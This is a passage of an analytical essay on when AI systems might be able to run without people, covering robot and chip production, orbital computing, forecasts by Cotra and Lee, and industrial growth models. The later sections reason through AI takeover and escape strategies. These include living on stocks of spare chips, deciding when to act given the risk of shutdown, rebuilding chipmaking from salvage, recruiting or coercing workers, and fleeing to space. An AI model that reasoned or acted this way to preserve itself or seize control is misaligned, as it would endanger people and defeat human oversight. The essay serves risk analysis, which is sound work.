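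Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what evidence would change their minds. Cotra would like to see a graph of how robotic hands are improving, and to know whether someone could build a great hand for 100 million dollars. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would expect this route to take longer. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines, with a person doing the last few per cent of the work, so a rapid rise in humanoids would suggest that he is wrong.

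### Computers in orbit

AI hardware already works in space. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a small satellite with an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. The company used the chip to run a version of Google's Gemma language model and to train a very small model on Shakespeare. In May 2025, China launched 12 satellites with AI computers, the first of a planned 2,800.

Ordinary computers can survive in space for a while. Hewlett Packard Enterprise kept standard servers on the International Space Station for nearly two years from 2017. They did useful work, but nine of their 20 solid-state drives failed. Google has fired protons at one of its AI accelerators to imitate radiation in low orbit. The memory began to malfunction only after nearly three times the dose that Google expects in five years. This result is encouraging for an AI on a satellite, but less so for one on an asteroid,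 where Earth's magnetic field gives no protection.

Companies have much bigger plans. Google intends to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. Lonestar, a company that wants to store data on the Moon, sent a small data centre there on a lander in early 2025. The equipment worked on the way, but the lander tipped over on arrival and soon ran out of power.

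All these computers came from factories on Earth. A network of a million of them in orbit would free AI systems from the power grid, but it would still depend on the same chip fabs as a million computers on the ground. It might depend on the fabs more, because a technician can't visit to replace a memory module.

Chipmaking in space has barely begun. In the 1990s, NASA grew thin semiconductor films in the very clean vacuum behind the Wake Shield Facility, a steel disc that the Space Shuttle released into orbit. The British company Space Forge launched a satellite in 2025 and used its furnace to produce the hot plasma needed to grow semiconductor crystals. The company plans to bring crystals grown in orbit back to Earth, where other companies would carry out the hundreds of remaining steps needed to turn them into chips.

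Making simpler parts has gone further. In 2024 a European printer on the International Space Station printed the first metal objects in orbit, using steel wire. Controllers on Earth ran the printer, and astronauts installed it and took out the finished objects.

Robots have also replaced parts in orbit. In 2007 the American military's Orbital Express mission used a robotic arm to install a battery and a computer on satellites while staff on the ground supervised. Engineers had designed both parts to come out easily, so the mission didn't show that a robot could do a very different job, such as finding a cracked solder joint inside a server.

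### What machines have done without people on hand

In the table, a function counts as shown if machines did the work automatically or under remote control, even if people supplied the equipment and materials. "In space" includes Mars. No test has combined all of these functions.

| Function | Best result so far | What people still supplied | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy: collecting it | Solar panels run satellites for years | The panels | Shown in space |
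| Energy: making solar cells from soil | Small cells on glass from simulated regolith | Perovskite and laboratory work | Not shown without people |
| Materials: oxygen from air | MOXIE made 122 grams on Mars | Equipment, power and planning | Shown in space |
| Materials: oxygen from rock | Automatic reactor in a vacuum chamber | Simulated soil, heat and fault-finding | Shown on Earth |
| Parts | Factories machine and mould parts unattended | Refined metal and plastic, tools, maintenance | Shown on Earth |
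| Chips | Fabs move and process wafers automatically | Maintenance, repair and supplies | Not shown without people |
| Assembly | Robots build robots for up to 30 days | Finished components | Shown on Earth |
| Repair: swapping planned modules | Orbital Express installed a battery and a computer | Spare modules and supervision | Shown in space |
| Repair: unexpected damage | Robots do parts of the job | Diagnosis of new faults, most of the handwork | Not shown without people |

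## Forecasts: when machines might do without people

Cotra and Lee have both estimated when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could keep copying themselves if every human died. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not to happen within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably carry on for centuries.

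Cotra and Lee debated when machines might do without people. Lee gave less than a 10% chance that this would happen within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen. His median estimate was 50 years.

Lee describes his forecast as a strong intuition from writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. Neither calculated the forecast with a model.

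### Why the dates are so far apart

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. His median forecast is 50 years, so he seems to expect the prototype itself to take 30 or 40. Cotra's forecast of a decade requires both an earlier prototype and a faster scale-up, since even a 10-year scale-up would fill the whole decade. She thinks today's robot bodies may be nearly good enough and mostly lack the software.

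Lee's main example of slow spread is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. Six years ago the robots worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of reliability problems, repair work and thin profit margins.

Cotra answers that AI companies are keener on new technology and less regulated than companies in most other industries. She doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked, because AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers. This is plausible for chip design and data centres but less convincing for mines and power grids, which governments regulate heavily and AI companies mostly don't own.

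They also disagree about the last 1% of tasks, which Lee expects companies to leave to people. He recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the related argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that "weak links", the tasks that machines can't yet do, will hold back the growth that AI could otherwise produce.

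Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks weak links matter less than this. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. That may be right about growth, but AI systems would still depend on people. If those people died, an economy 20 times the size of today's would still stop. Very fast industrial growth could therefore come years before AI systems could do without people.

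Cotra's other route uses small self-copying machines, based partly on biology, instead of robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours, which gives an idea of how fast such machines might multiply. But duckweed only makes more duckweed, and nobody knows how to get anything like it to build computers. Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near making a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks enough smart AIs would probably find a way, but that it could take decades. Cotra doesn't think anyone can be confident that the probability is very low. Evidence about humanoid robots can't settle this part of the disagreement.

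### How many people an AI population needs

An AI population could depend on far fewer people long before it could do without them. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. He expects such a society would also need tens of millions of people, spread across sites like the Chilean mine he describes.

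Cotra cares how many workers an AI would need because that number affects how hard it would be for the AI to seize control. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, the AI would need only a small group of people, who could be coerced or join it willingly. Suppose each worker costs $100,000 a year. Paying 20 million of them would take $2 trillion, but paying 10,000 would take $1 billion, an ordinary payroll for a large company. Ten thousand people could also live on a few guarded sites, where the rest of humanity couldn't persuade them to stop work. Most people would then have lost their leverage over the AI, even though it still depended on some.

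A low number would also make the final step easier. Lee points out that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them.

Nobody has yet mapped the production chain as Cotra would like, and it would be difficult for several reasons:

- *The chain has no clear edge.* Collier asked how to separate chips and energy from the rest of the economy. A fab needs technicians, and technicians need farmers and doctors.
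- *Most workers serve other customers too.* Counting only AI's share of their time would give too low a figure, since even a small AI population would need a complete fab and people to maintain it.
- *Companies keep the details secret.* An engineer at a Samsung fab in the US makes this complaint in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*.
- *The answer depends on the period.* A data centre would miss grid operators within days, but it might not miss the people who grow silicon crystals for years.

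Some estimates cover small parts of the production chain. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) calculates that factories making ten million humanoid robots a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, excluding the people who make the parts.

### Models of a robot-driven expansion

If robots could do all the work of making robots, factories and power stations, industry could grow much faster than it does now. In 2025, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson described this possibility in *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research group Forethought. In their account, AI first directs human workers, then robot factories build more robot factories, and later the machines may become very small.

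*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, estimates growth from the return on buying a robot. A $100,000 humanoid that earned 200% a year would pay for itself in under six months. If its owners spent all the earnings on more robots, the number of robots would double about every four months. This calculation considers only money, and the number could grow that fast only if new robots could be built quickly enough.

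Binder starts from production instead. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, the beginning of his 2026 technical series, uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then replaces the workers with robots and computers. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, output has to satisfy

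x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the yearly output of every industry, A gives the materials and services each one uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it needs for each unit of output. The highest g that works is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the same mathematician who designed the self-copying machine. The doubling time is 0.69/g.

In his central case, a robot costs $30,000 and replaces one worker. He uses an existing estimate that matching a human brain takes about a thousand trillion calculations a second, though the plausible range of that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

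| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Central case, equipment used as much as today | 15 months (g = 0.56) |
| Central case, equipment used as intensively as in an emergency | 10 to 11 months (g = 0.79) |
| Robots and computing ten times as expensive, equipment used as much as today | Just over 2 years |
| Half of all output goes to people instead of growth | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear replace fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

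The price of robots has surprisingly little effect on the results, because machinery, metals and buildings make up most of what the economy has to copy. Poorer ores also make little difference, since mining is only about 1% of output.

These doubling times apply to an economy already organised for growth, and today's makes too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* therefore models the transition. In its simplest version, investors put a fraction s of today's output Y into an automated sector each year. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K follows

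dK/dt = gK + sY

and total output doubles after

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

where κ is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output. The logarithm means that a large change in investment has a small effect on T. Investing 13% of national output gives a doubling in about five years, while 0.1% still gives one in about twelve.

In the full version, which allows for consumption and construction delays, energy output takes four or five years to double and roughly two more to double again. With equipment running around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* looks at how much faster growth could be if firms redesigned production around cheap machine labour.

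All these times run from the day AI can do every job, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. Cotra and Lee can use his model to estimate how fast the last stage might go, but not when it will begin.

It may also be too optimistic about chips. A commenter on the first part of the series thought chips could become the main bottleneck. Binder replied that they are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted he hadn't looked into it in detail and the tables might obscure the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry.

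The Samsung engineer is much more pessimistic. Even with capable humanoids and an AI that did all office work at ten times human speed, the engineer expects output of advanced chips to grow by about 17 or 18% a year, instead of 14%, over the next two or three years. The doubling time would fall from 5.3 years to a little over four. Fabs are already so automated that robots would have little left to speed up, and lithography machines and test wafers would still take months. The engineer calls the estimate "ultimately a guess".

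Both could be right, since the engineer is describing the next few years with today's suppliers, and Binder is describing an economy rebuilt for growth. But extra steel can't make up for a shortage of the chips that AI systems run on. If chip output kept doubling only every four years, the rest of industry could grow quickly while the number of AI systems grew slowly.

Two other models give later dates, though both depend heavily on what their creators put in. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, treat humanoids as a population that grows when

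(r/δ) × e^(Ka) > 1

Here r is the rate at which each robot contributes to making new ones, δ the rate at which robots retire, a the number of robots in billions, and K a measure of whether each robot becomes more or less productive as the total grows. With K at zero, this is the same as the earlier condition that machines must be built faster than they fail. Their baseline has four billion humanoids and 10.2 billion people in 2100. Robots match the number of people by 2050 only in a test that Zaccone and colleagues call deliberately extreme, in which robots start helping to build one another in 2035. The baseline assumes a market forecast of a billion humanoids in 2050, so it isn't independent evidence for that number.

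*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which AI automates a cognitive task after 11.5 years and a physical one after 92. The gap of about 81 years comes from assuming that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing and that the supply of computing grows by about 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year, the gap would be about 23 years.

### From today's output to 20 million robots

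Even the number of humanoids that companies ship is uncertain. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports worldwide counts of over 22,000 from Counterpoint Research and 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites an even higher figure from another Chinese body. Counterpoint then counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

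Counterpoint's third-quarter figure is equivalent to 64,000 a year. Suppose output starts at that rate on 1 October 2026 and the goal is 20 million robots, to match Lee's "tens of millions" of workers. If yearly output starts at R₀ and doubles every T years, the number built after t years is

N = R₀ × (T/0.69) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

| Output doubles every | Output at the end of 2030 | 20 million built by | Output by then |
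|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 23 million a year | Early 2031 | 28 million a year |
| 12 months | 1.2 million a year | Mid-2034 | 14 million a year |

The six-month doubling time is the trend Denain and Rivière found for 2022 to 2025. They consider it unreliable because the trend started from a few hundred robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Cotra used yearly doubling as a hypothetical in the debate. If the highest Chinese count is right, output is nearly twice as large as assumed here, but that would bring the dates forward by at most one doubling time.

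Denain and Rivière also estimated how many humanoids factories could make if demand surged at the end of 2027. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. The yearly path is slightly below their cautious range, while the six-month path is far above it. One obstacle is the supply of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. Current world production would limit humanoids to about 500,000 a year, and the six-month path would reach that limit in spring 2028. Gear makers can expand, but robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many gears each.

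The projection counts every robot built, including those that no longer work. If robots lasted two years on average, the target dates would slip by about three months on the faster path and nine months on the slower one. Wear would matter much more once growth stopped, because keeping 20 million robots in service would take ten million replacements a year.

It also assumes that a robot can do a worker's job. A capable robot working around the clock could put in the hours of about four people, so 20 million might be more than enough, but robots that can only greet visitors would add nothing to the workforce. More importantly, people still make these robots and their gears, chips and electricity, so reaching 20 million would not show that the robots could make the next 20 million by themselves.

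### AI production supremacy

In her later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a stage beyond bare self-sufficiency, AI production supremacy. She uses "AI production" to mean everything involved in making and running AI systems, including chips, fabs, the makers of fab equipment and power plants. At that stage people would only hinder the work, as they already do in chess, where a human who joins a strong program can only slow it down or make it play worse.

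She expects AI research to be automated first. AI systems may already be close to making some research progress without people, and she expects them to matter more than human researchers a couple of years after they reach that point. Supremacy in research might take one more year. The resulting AIs could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so automating production would mainly require installing them in enough places and building enough machines for them to control.

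"Mainly" is a broad qualifier here. If Lee is right about robot bodies, or the Samsung engineer is right about chips, building those machines would be the slow part, and AI research supremacy could come decades before AI production supremacy.

Cotra thinks AIs that reached production supremacy would beat people at almost any physical task with a measurable result, including launching objects into space or terraforming a planet. She thinks every country would by then depend on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. She places this stage well after AI first becomes barely self-sufficient.

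### What would change their minds

| What to watch | How it would change the forecast | What 2026 has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humanoids | Lee would move his dates earlier if it rose rapidly, even if the robots weren't very good | Over 38,000 shipped by the end of September; first-half shipments were almost four times those of a year earlier |
| Cost and ease of repair | Lee would move his dates earlier if these improved faster than he expects | Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500; makers publish little about repairs |
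| General-purpose robotics | Cotra would move her dates later on the robot route if it stagnated | It has not stagnated; robots can do some unfamiliar tasks with coaching |
| Automation of chips and power | Cotra would expect slower progress if machines didn't take over more of the work | Robots are testing simple repairs in data centres, but nobody has measured the whole chain |
| Yearly output of EUV machines | The Samsung engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML pass 200 within two years | No sign yet of growth on that scale; ASML delivered 48 in 2025 |

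The number of robots has changed most clearly, and by Lee's own test this change is evidence against his dates. Morgan Stanley had to raise its estimate of China's 2026 humanoid robot shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, Liao (2026) reported in July in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*.

How buyers use the robots also supports Lee. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) describes progress in industry, but HumanoidMegaHub attributes most of the third quarter's growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. A robot that greets visitors can go back to its maker when an elbow motor fails. Lee is waiting for robots that can work in a mine or a fab for years at a reasonable repair cost, and the 2026 sales figures don't show how close anyone is to building one.

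## Reasoned arguments: would dependence restrain an AI or keep it on Earth?

Forecasts about robots and chips suggest when AI systems could do without people, but they don't settle what an AI would choose to do while it still needed people. Nobody has observed an AI making that choice, so arguments about it are based on the AI's likely incentives.

### Killing the maintainers

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about AI takeover, wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could look like everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". In its essay, AI Impacts replies that people could lose such a conflict without the AI winning. If everyone died in a world like today's, the AI would lose its power supply and its source of new chips, so the killing would be a murder-suicide.

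AI Impacts accepts that the AI might work out how to run everything by itself, but says the AI couldn't be sure without trying. Even robots with perfect hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have hands that could do a toolmaker's job but few could do it without years of training.

The AI could practise first, but AI Impacts expects people to notice. It also warns people against requesting such practice, for example by asking an AI to design self-copying space probes to show that it can recreate itself. Noticing helps only if someone treats the practice as a warning, and a company that automated a chip factory would probably announce it to investors as good news. A commenter on *One does not simply replace the humans*, a similar argument on the forum LessWrong, wrote ironically that luckily nobody would help make AIs that run on their own, implying that people would.

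AI Impacts also considers an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, and argues that without long-term goals it would have less reason to seek power or kill anyone. This is a fair answer about deliberate plans, but it doesn't cover mistakes. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), one reader worried about an outcome more like a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war. A fairly weak AI might seize computers and communications, do enormous damage, and only later discover that nobody is left to make repairs. Its dependence on people wouldn't deter it, because it wouldn't understand that dependence when it acted.

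Another reader made the opposite objection, that an AI able to kill everyone at once would surely foresee such an obvious mistake, and that Yudkowsky's scenario assumes the AI has already made itself independent. This is a good reply to the essay's criticism of Yudkowsky. But a hostile AI that foresaw the problem would still have to wait for the power stations and other machines it needed, so dependence affects when it would act more than whether it would.

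Vermeer reached a similar view by asking what an AI would need to cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he lists four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to get people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. He concludes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. In her debate with Lee, Cotra also says that full extinction seems to require self-sufficient AI.

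People could also lose to an AI without going extinct, however. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI doesn't need its own robotic infrastructure to rule over people, though it would need it to rule a world without them.

### Living on stocks

The murder-suicide argument may also overstate what the AI would need. It wouldn't need a working fab on the first day if it could expect to have one before it ran out of working chips. Until then it could use fuel, electricity and materials that people no longer needed.

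Suppose the AI has C usable chips and keeps M of them running. If a running chip lasts τ years on average and an unused one doesn't deteriorate, the store of spares lasts

T = τ × (C/M − 1)

An AI that took over a cluster of 100,000 accelerators could keep 10,000 running for 54 years by using the rest as spares, assuming a mean life of six years. If 2% of the spares deteriorated each year, they would last about 37 years. The 10,000 running accelerators would need about 14 MW, which a solar farm with some 190,000 panels could supply on average. The AI would have to disconnect the farm from the dead grid and either add a lot of batteries or run mainly by day.

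Lee thought people might need decades to restart the fabs without their staff. With a stock of spares that lasts 37 to 54 years, an AI attempting the same task might finish in time, but it would be taking a risk. This weakens the claim that an AI would certainly doom itself by killing the people who maintain it, but not the argument about space, because a probe would have to carry all its spares.

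An AI weighing up this gamble would also have to consider the danger of waiting, since people might switch it off or build a rival. Say it gives itself a 30% chance of rebuilding in time if it acts now, and 95% if it first waits ten years while companies automate more of the work. If people have a probability r of stopping it each year, waiting succeeds with probability

P = 0.95 × (1 − r)¹⁰

With r at 5%, P is 57%, so waiting is the better choice. If r is above about 11%, acting now is better. The numbers are invented, but in general, dependence should restrain an AI less if it expects people to shut it down soon anyway.

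### Starting again from salvage

Stocks are useful only if something can fetch and install them. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes a hypothetical Earth without people where one AI server still works, with a solar panel and one robot that it controls. The robot builds a second one from old car parts. The two then build two more, and the number keeps doubling.

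This would remove the main limit on how long a small solar-powered system can run, which is that nobody replaces its broken parts. Solar panels last for decades, and homes, offices and data centres would contain plenty of chips. Robots could also repair each other. An AI on Earth could search all of this equipment for parts, an advantage it would lose on an asteroid, where it would have only rock.

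A common objection is that each robot would be cruder than the one that built it. Suppose the first robot builds two copies a year for three years, making six in all, and each generation works 30% more slowly than the last. By the sixth generation after the first robot, the average robot makes less than one copy before it fails. The population dies out after producing about 970 robots.

That decline isn't inevitable, because tools can make things more accurate than themselves. A machinist can produce three flat plates by repeatedly rubbing them together in pairs and scraping off the high spots, even if none was flat at first. The AI could also start with more than one robot, since companies have already made tens of thousands of humanoids, and save the best ones for delicate work. It is much less clear whether today's models could do that work.

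Making chips would still be the hardest part, though an AI could choose a simpler method than EUV. Electron-beam lithography draws a circuit directly with a focused beam of electrons. Chipmakers already use it to make the masks that hold the patterns for other lithography machines. It can draw very fine lines without EUV's tin droplets and mirrors, but it is extremely slow. The minimum time to expose one layer is

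t = D × A × f / I

where D is the electric charge needed per unit area, A the area of the wafer, f the fraction of it to expose and I the beam current. With a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, 30% of a 300 mm wafer to expose and a current of 10 nanoamperes, each layer takes about 25 days.

The AI with 10,000 accelerators would need 84 wafers of processors a year, each with 15 very fine layers. Drawing those layers would keep about 85 electron-beam machines busy all year. No commercial chipmaker would accept such a slow process, but an AI with no competitors might. It would still need the rest of the fab, including etching machines, clean rooms and purified chemicals, and a way to make memory.

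Guesses in online debates about how long the rebuilding would take run to centuries, and one is 3,000 years. If it took 300 years, which is at the lower end, the AI could run only about 2,000 of its 100,000 accelerators at a time, even if the spares never deteriorated. Salvage therefore gives the AI a chance to recover, but the AI may not have enough time.

### How much computing would each robot need?

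Byrnes accepts that his story "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to run. The robots would then use up the salvageable chips long before they could make more.

He thinks the true number is far lower. He gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU would be enough to run an AI that matched John von Neumann's scientific ability at human speed. His estimate is for a future kind of AI, after a few years of work to make it efficient, and excludes the computing needed to train it.

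Byrnes's estimate starts with the brain, which has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ in total. At one calculation per signal, that is at most 10¹⁴ calculations a second, and an RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10¹³. Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ generous because an AI wouldn't have to imitate each nerve cell. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

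Joe Carlsmith, whose report Byrnes adapted, more cautiously allowed for as many as 10¹⁵ signals a second and 100 calculations per signal. The total, 10¹⁷ calculations a second, would take about 1,200 of these GPUs.

The table shows how much the disagreement matters. It assumes one AI per robot, 450 watts per GPU and an average of 75 watts per solar panel, and leaves out the power the robots themselves use.

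| Estimate | GPUs per AI | Solar panels per AI | Robots that 100,000 GPUs could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 1 | 6 | 100,000 |
| Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher | 1,000 | 6,000 | 100 |
| Median forecast on Metaculus, early 2023 | 3,600 | 22,000 | 28 |
| The case in which Byrnes's story fails | 10,000 | 60,000 | 10 |

Cannell's figure is for training an AI, which can take more hardware than running it, and he bases it on memory rather than speed. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median estimate from 108 people was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thinks this is more than 3,000 times too high. He suspects that some forecasters assumed no important improvements in algorithms.

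Memory is a weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, partly because of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of its own memory, so an AI at the new limit would need five of them or have to use slower memory elsewhere in the PC. Byrnes kept his original probabilities.

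He thinks that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with much more hardware. Today's language models are some evidence for this, since the largest downloadable ones typically need one or two servers with eight accelerators each. That is well above one gaming GPU but far below 10,000 of them.

Robots could also share an AI, with simple onboard software handling walking and gripping and the AI handling only difficult decisions. Byrnes notes that this would reduce the number of GPUs needed by a constant factor, but the factor could be large. If each robot needed help 1% of the time, one AI could supervise nearly 100 robots. Even at 10,000 GPUs per AI, 100,000 GPUs could then run almost 1,000 robots instead of ten. Worn-out robots and the difficulty of making chips therefore look more likely to stop the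 rebuilding than a shortage of computing power.

### Workers without goodwill

An AI can depend on a power station without depending on the goodwill of the station's staff. The staff normally don't know what the data centres on their grid are computing, and they work because someone pays them.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) argues more generally that AIs wouldn't need bodies to gain physical power. They could earn money and use promises, deception or threats to recruit people. Those people could hold property and servers for them, and the authorities might find it hard to recognise the danger because the official owners would be human. Karnofsky calls the details speculative, and he assumes a very large population of AIs with roughly human skills that work together against people. But AIs could obtain human labour under much weaker assumptions, since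 a single AI with a bank account and a human intermediary could hire an electrician.

AI Impacts thinks an AI would find it much harder to persuade or enslave everyone with the necessary skills than to win over a small, carefully chosen group. The workers are spread around the world and have different loyalties. This difficulty is a strong objection to a plan that needs their active support, but most of them would only have to keep doing their ordinary jobs.

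Coercion can also keep an industry running. During the Second World War, factories in occupied Czechoslovakia went on making weapons for Germany. Some workers responded to the occupiers' hostility by slowing or sabotaging production, which reduced the supply of weapons but did not stop it.

Lee doubts that people would put up with an AI that directed them through cameras and earpieces, and says he hopes they wouldn't. Many warehouse workers and delivery drivers already take instructions from software all day. But they can resign, and human managers are still responsible for their conditions, so their compliance is only partial evidence that people would obey an AI that ruled them.

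If all the necessary workers stopped at once, they could shut the AI down, but that would be difficult to organise. A power station crew that walked out alone would lose its wages, and others might take its place. A wider strike would also cut off power to hospitals and homes. An AI would therefore have good reason to keep the workers well paid or to prevent them from organising.

Dependence also would not protect everyone equally. Even the tens of millions of workers that Lee has in mind would be less than 1% of the world's population. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, which extends the protection to many more people. But dependence would still give the AI no practical reason to look after people its workers didn't need, or to let people choose their government.

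This protection might not last. One reader who replied to *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expected that the quickest and least resource-intensive way for an AI to become self-sufficient would involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations. Zvi's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* considers how people might gradually lose influence as AI takes over their work. He accepts that the system would need to keep people around to do the work, but adds, "For now. Later, it won't."

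An AI that earned its own income and paid its own server bills would benefit from a healthy economy, so dependence can make peaceful trade attractive while it lasts. A lasting agreement would be harder to reach, because neither side could easily prove that the AI would keep its promises once it no longer needed anyone, or that people would never use the off switch. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can lead to conflict even when both sides would do better under an agreement they could trust.

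### Leaving Earth as a strategy

Even an AI that could thrive in space might not leave people alone. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI can have Earth as well as everywhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how people treat chimpanzees. Most people have nothing against chimpanzees and some work hard to protect them, but people still destroy chimpanzee habitat for land and wood, despite having plenty of other land.

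The argument depends on the AI always wanting more. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some desires have a limit, such as a diver's desire for oxygen, and others don't. An AI with many goals would find a use for all the resources it can reach if even one of those goals had no limit. Even a simple goal might be enough, because an AI that wanted only to paint a car red could spend more and more effort on making sure that the car was red and that nobody could repaint it.

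Yudkowsky and Soares may be too confident about this step. An AI could have a goal without a limit and still give it little weight compared with avoiding conflict. It could also care somewhat about people, in which case leaving them one planet out of many would be a small sacrifice. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such an AI would give up little by leaving people alone, but they argue that it would still need a reason to give up anything.

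They add two reasons for concern that apply even if the AI could be satisfied. It would start on Earth, where the nearest mines and factories are, and might make the planet uninhabitable while gathering resources to expand. People could also build a rival superintelligence. *But why would the AI kill us?* raises the same danger to explain why an AI indifferent to people might not ignore them.

An AI that left Earth early might also face a rival. If it fled with a few servers, people would still have nearly all the world's chips and could use them to build a more capable successor. That successor might one day reach the asteroid belt with far better equipment.

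All of this concerns an AI that could already support itself. If the futility argument is sound, a newly powerful AI that still relied on human industry could survive in space for a while but couldn't build the industry it needed to develop. If it had long-term goals, it would then have a reason to stay on Earth, where chips are made. It could trade with people, wait quietly for more automation, or try to take control of the industry it depended on.

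Even if escaping Earth would be futile, that is no reason to expect an AI to choose trade with people. Its choice would depend on its goals, on how likely people were to switch it off, and on whether either side could trust an agreement. If escape is futile, an AI that saw people as a threat is also less likely to simply leave, which is the most comfortable outcome and the one Uproxx imagined. An AI that can't prosper elsewhere has more at stake on Earth, so the futility of escape is no evidence that the AI is harmless.

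An AI that expected people to delete it tomorrow might still try to escape on a space probe, since even a decade or two on slowly failing chips would be better than deletion. But software can send away a copy of itself without leaving, and any copy still on Earth would have the same reasons as before to bargain, hide or seek control.
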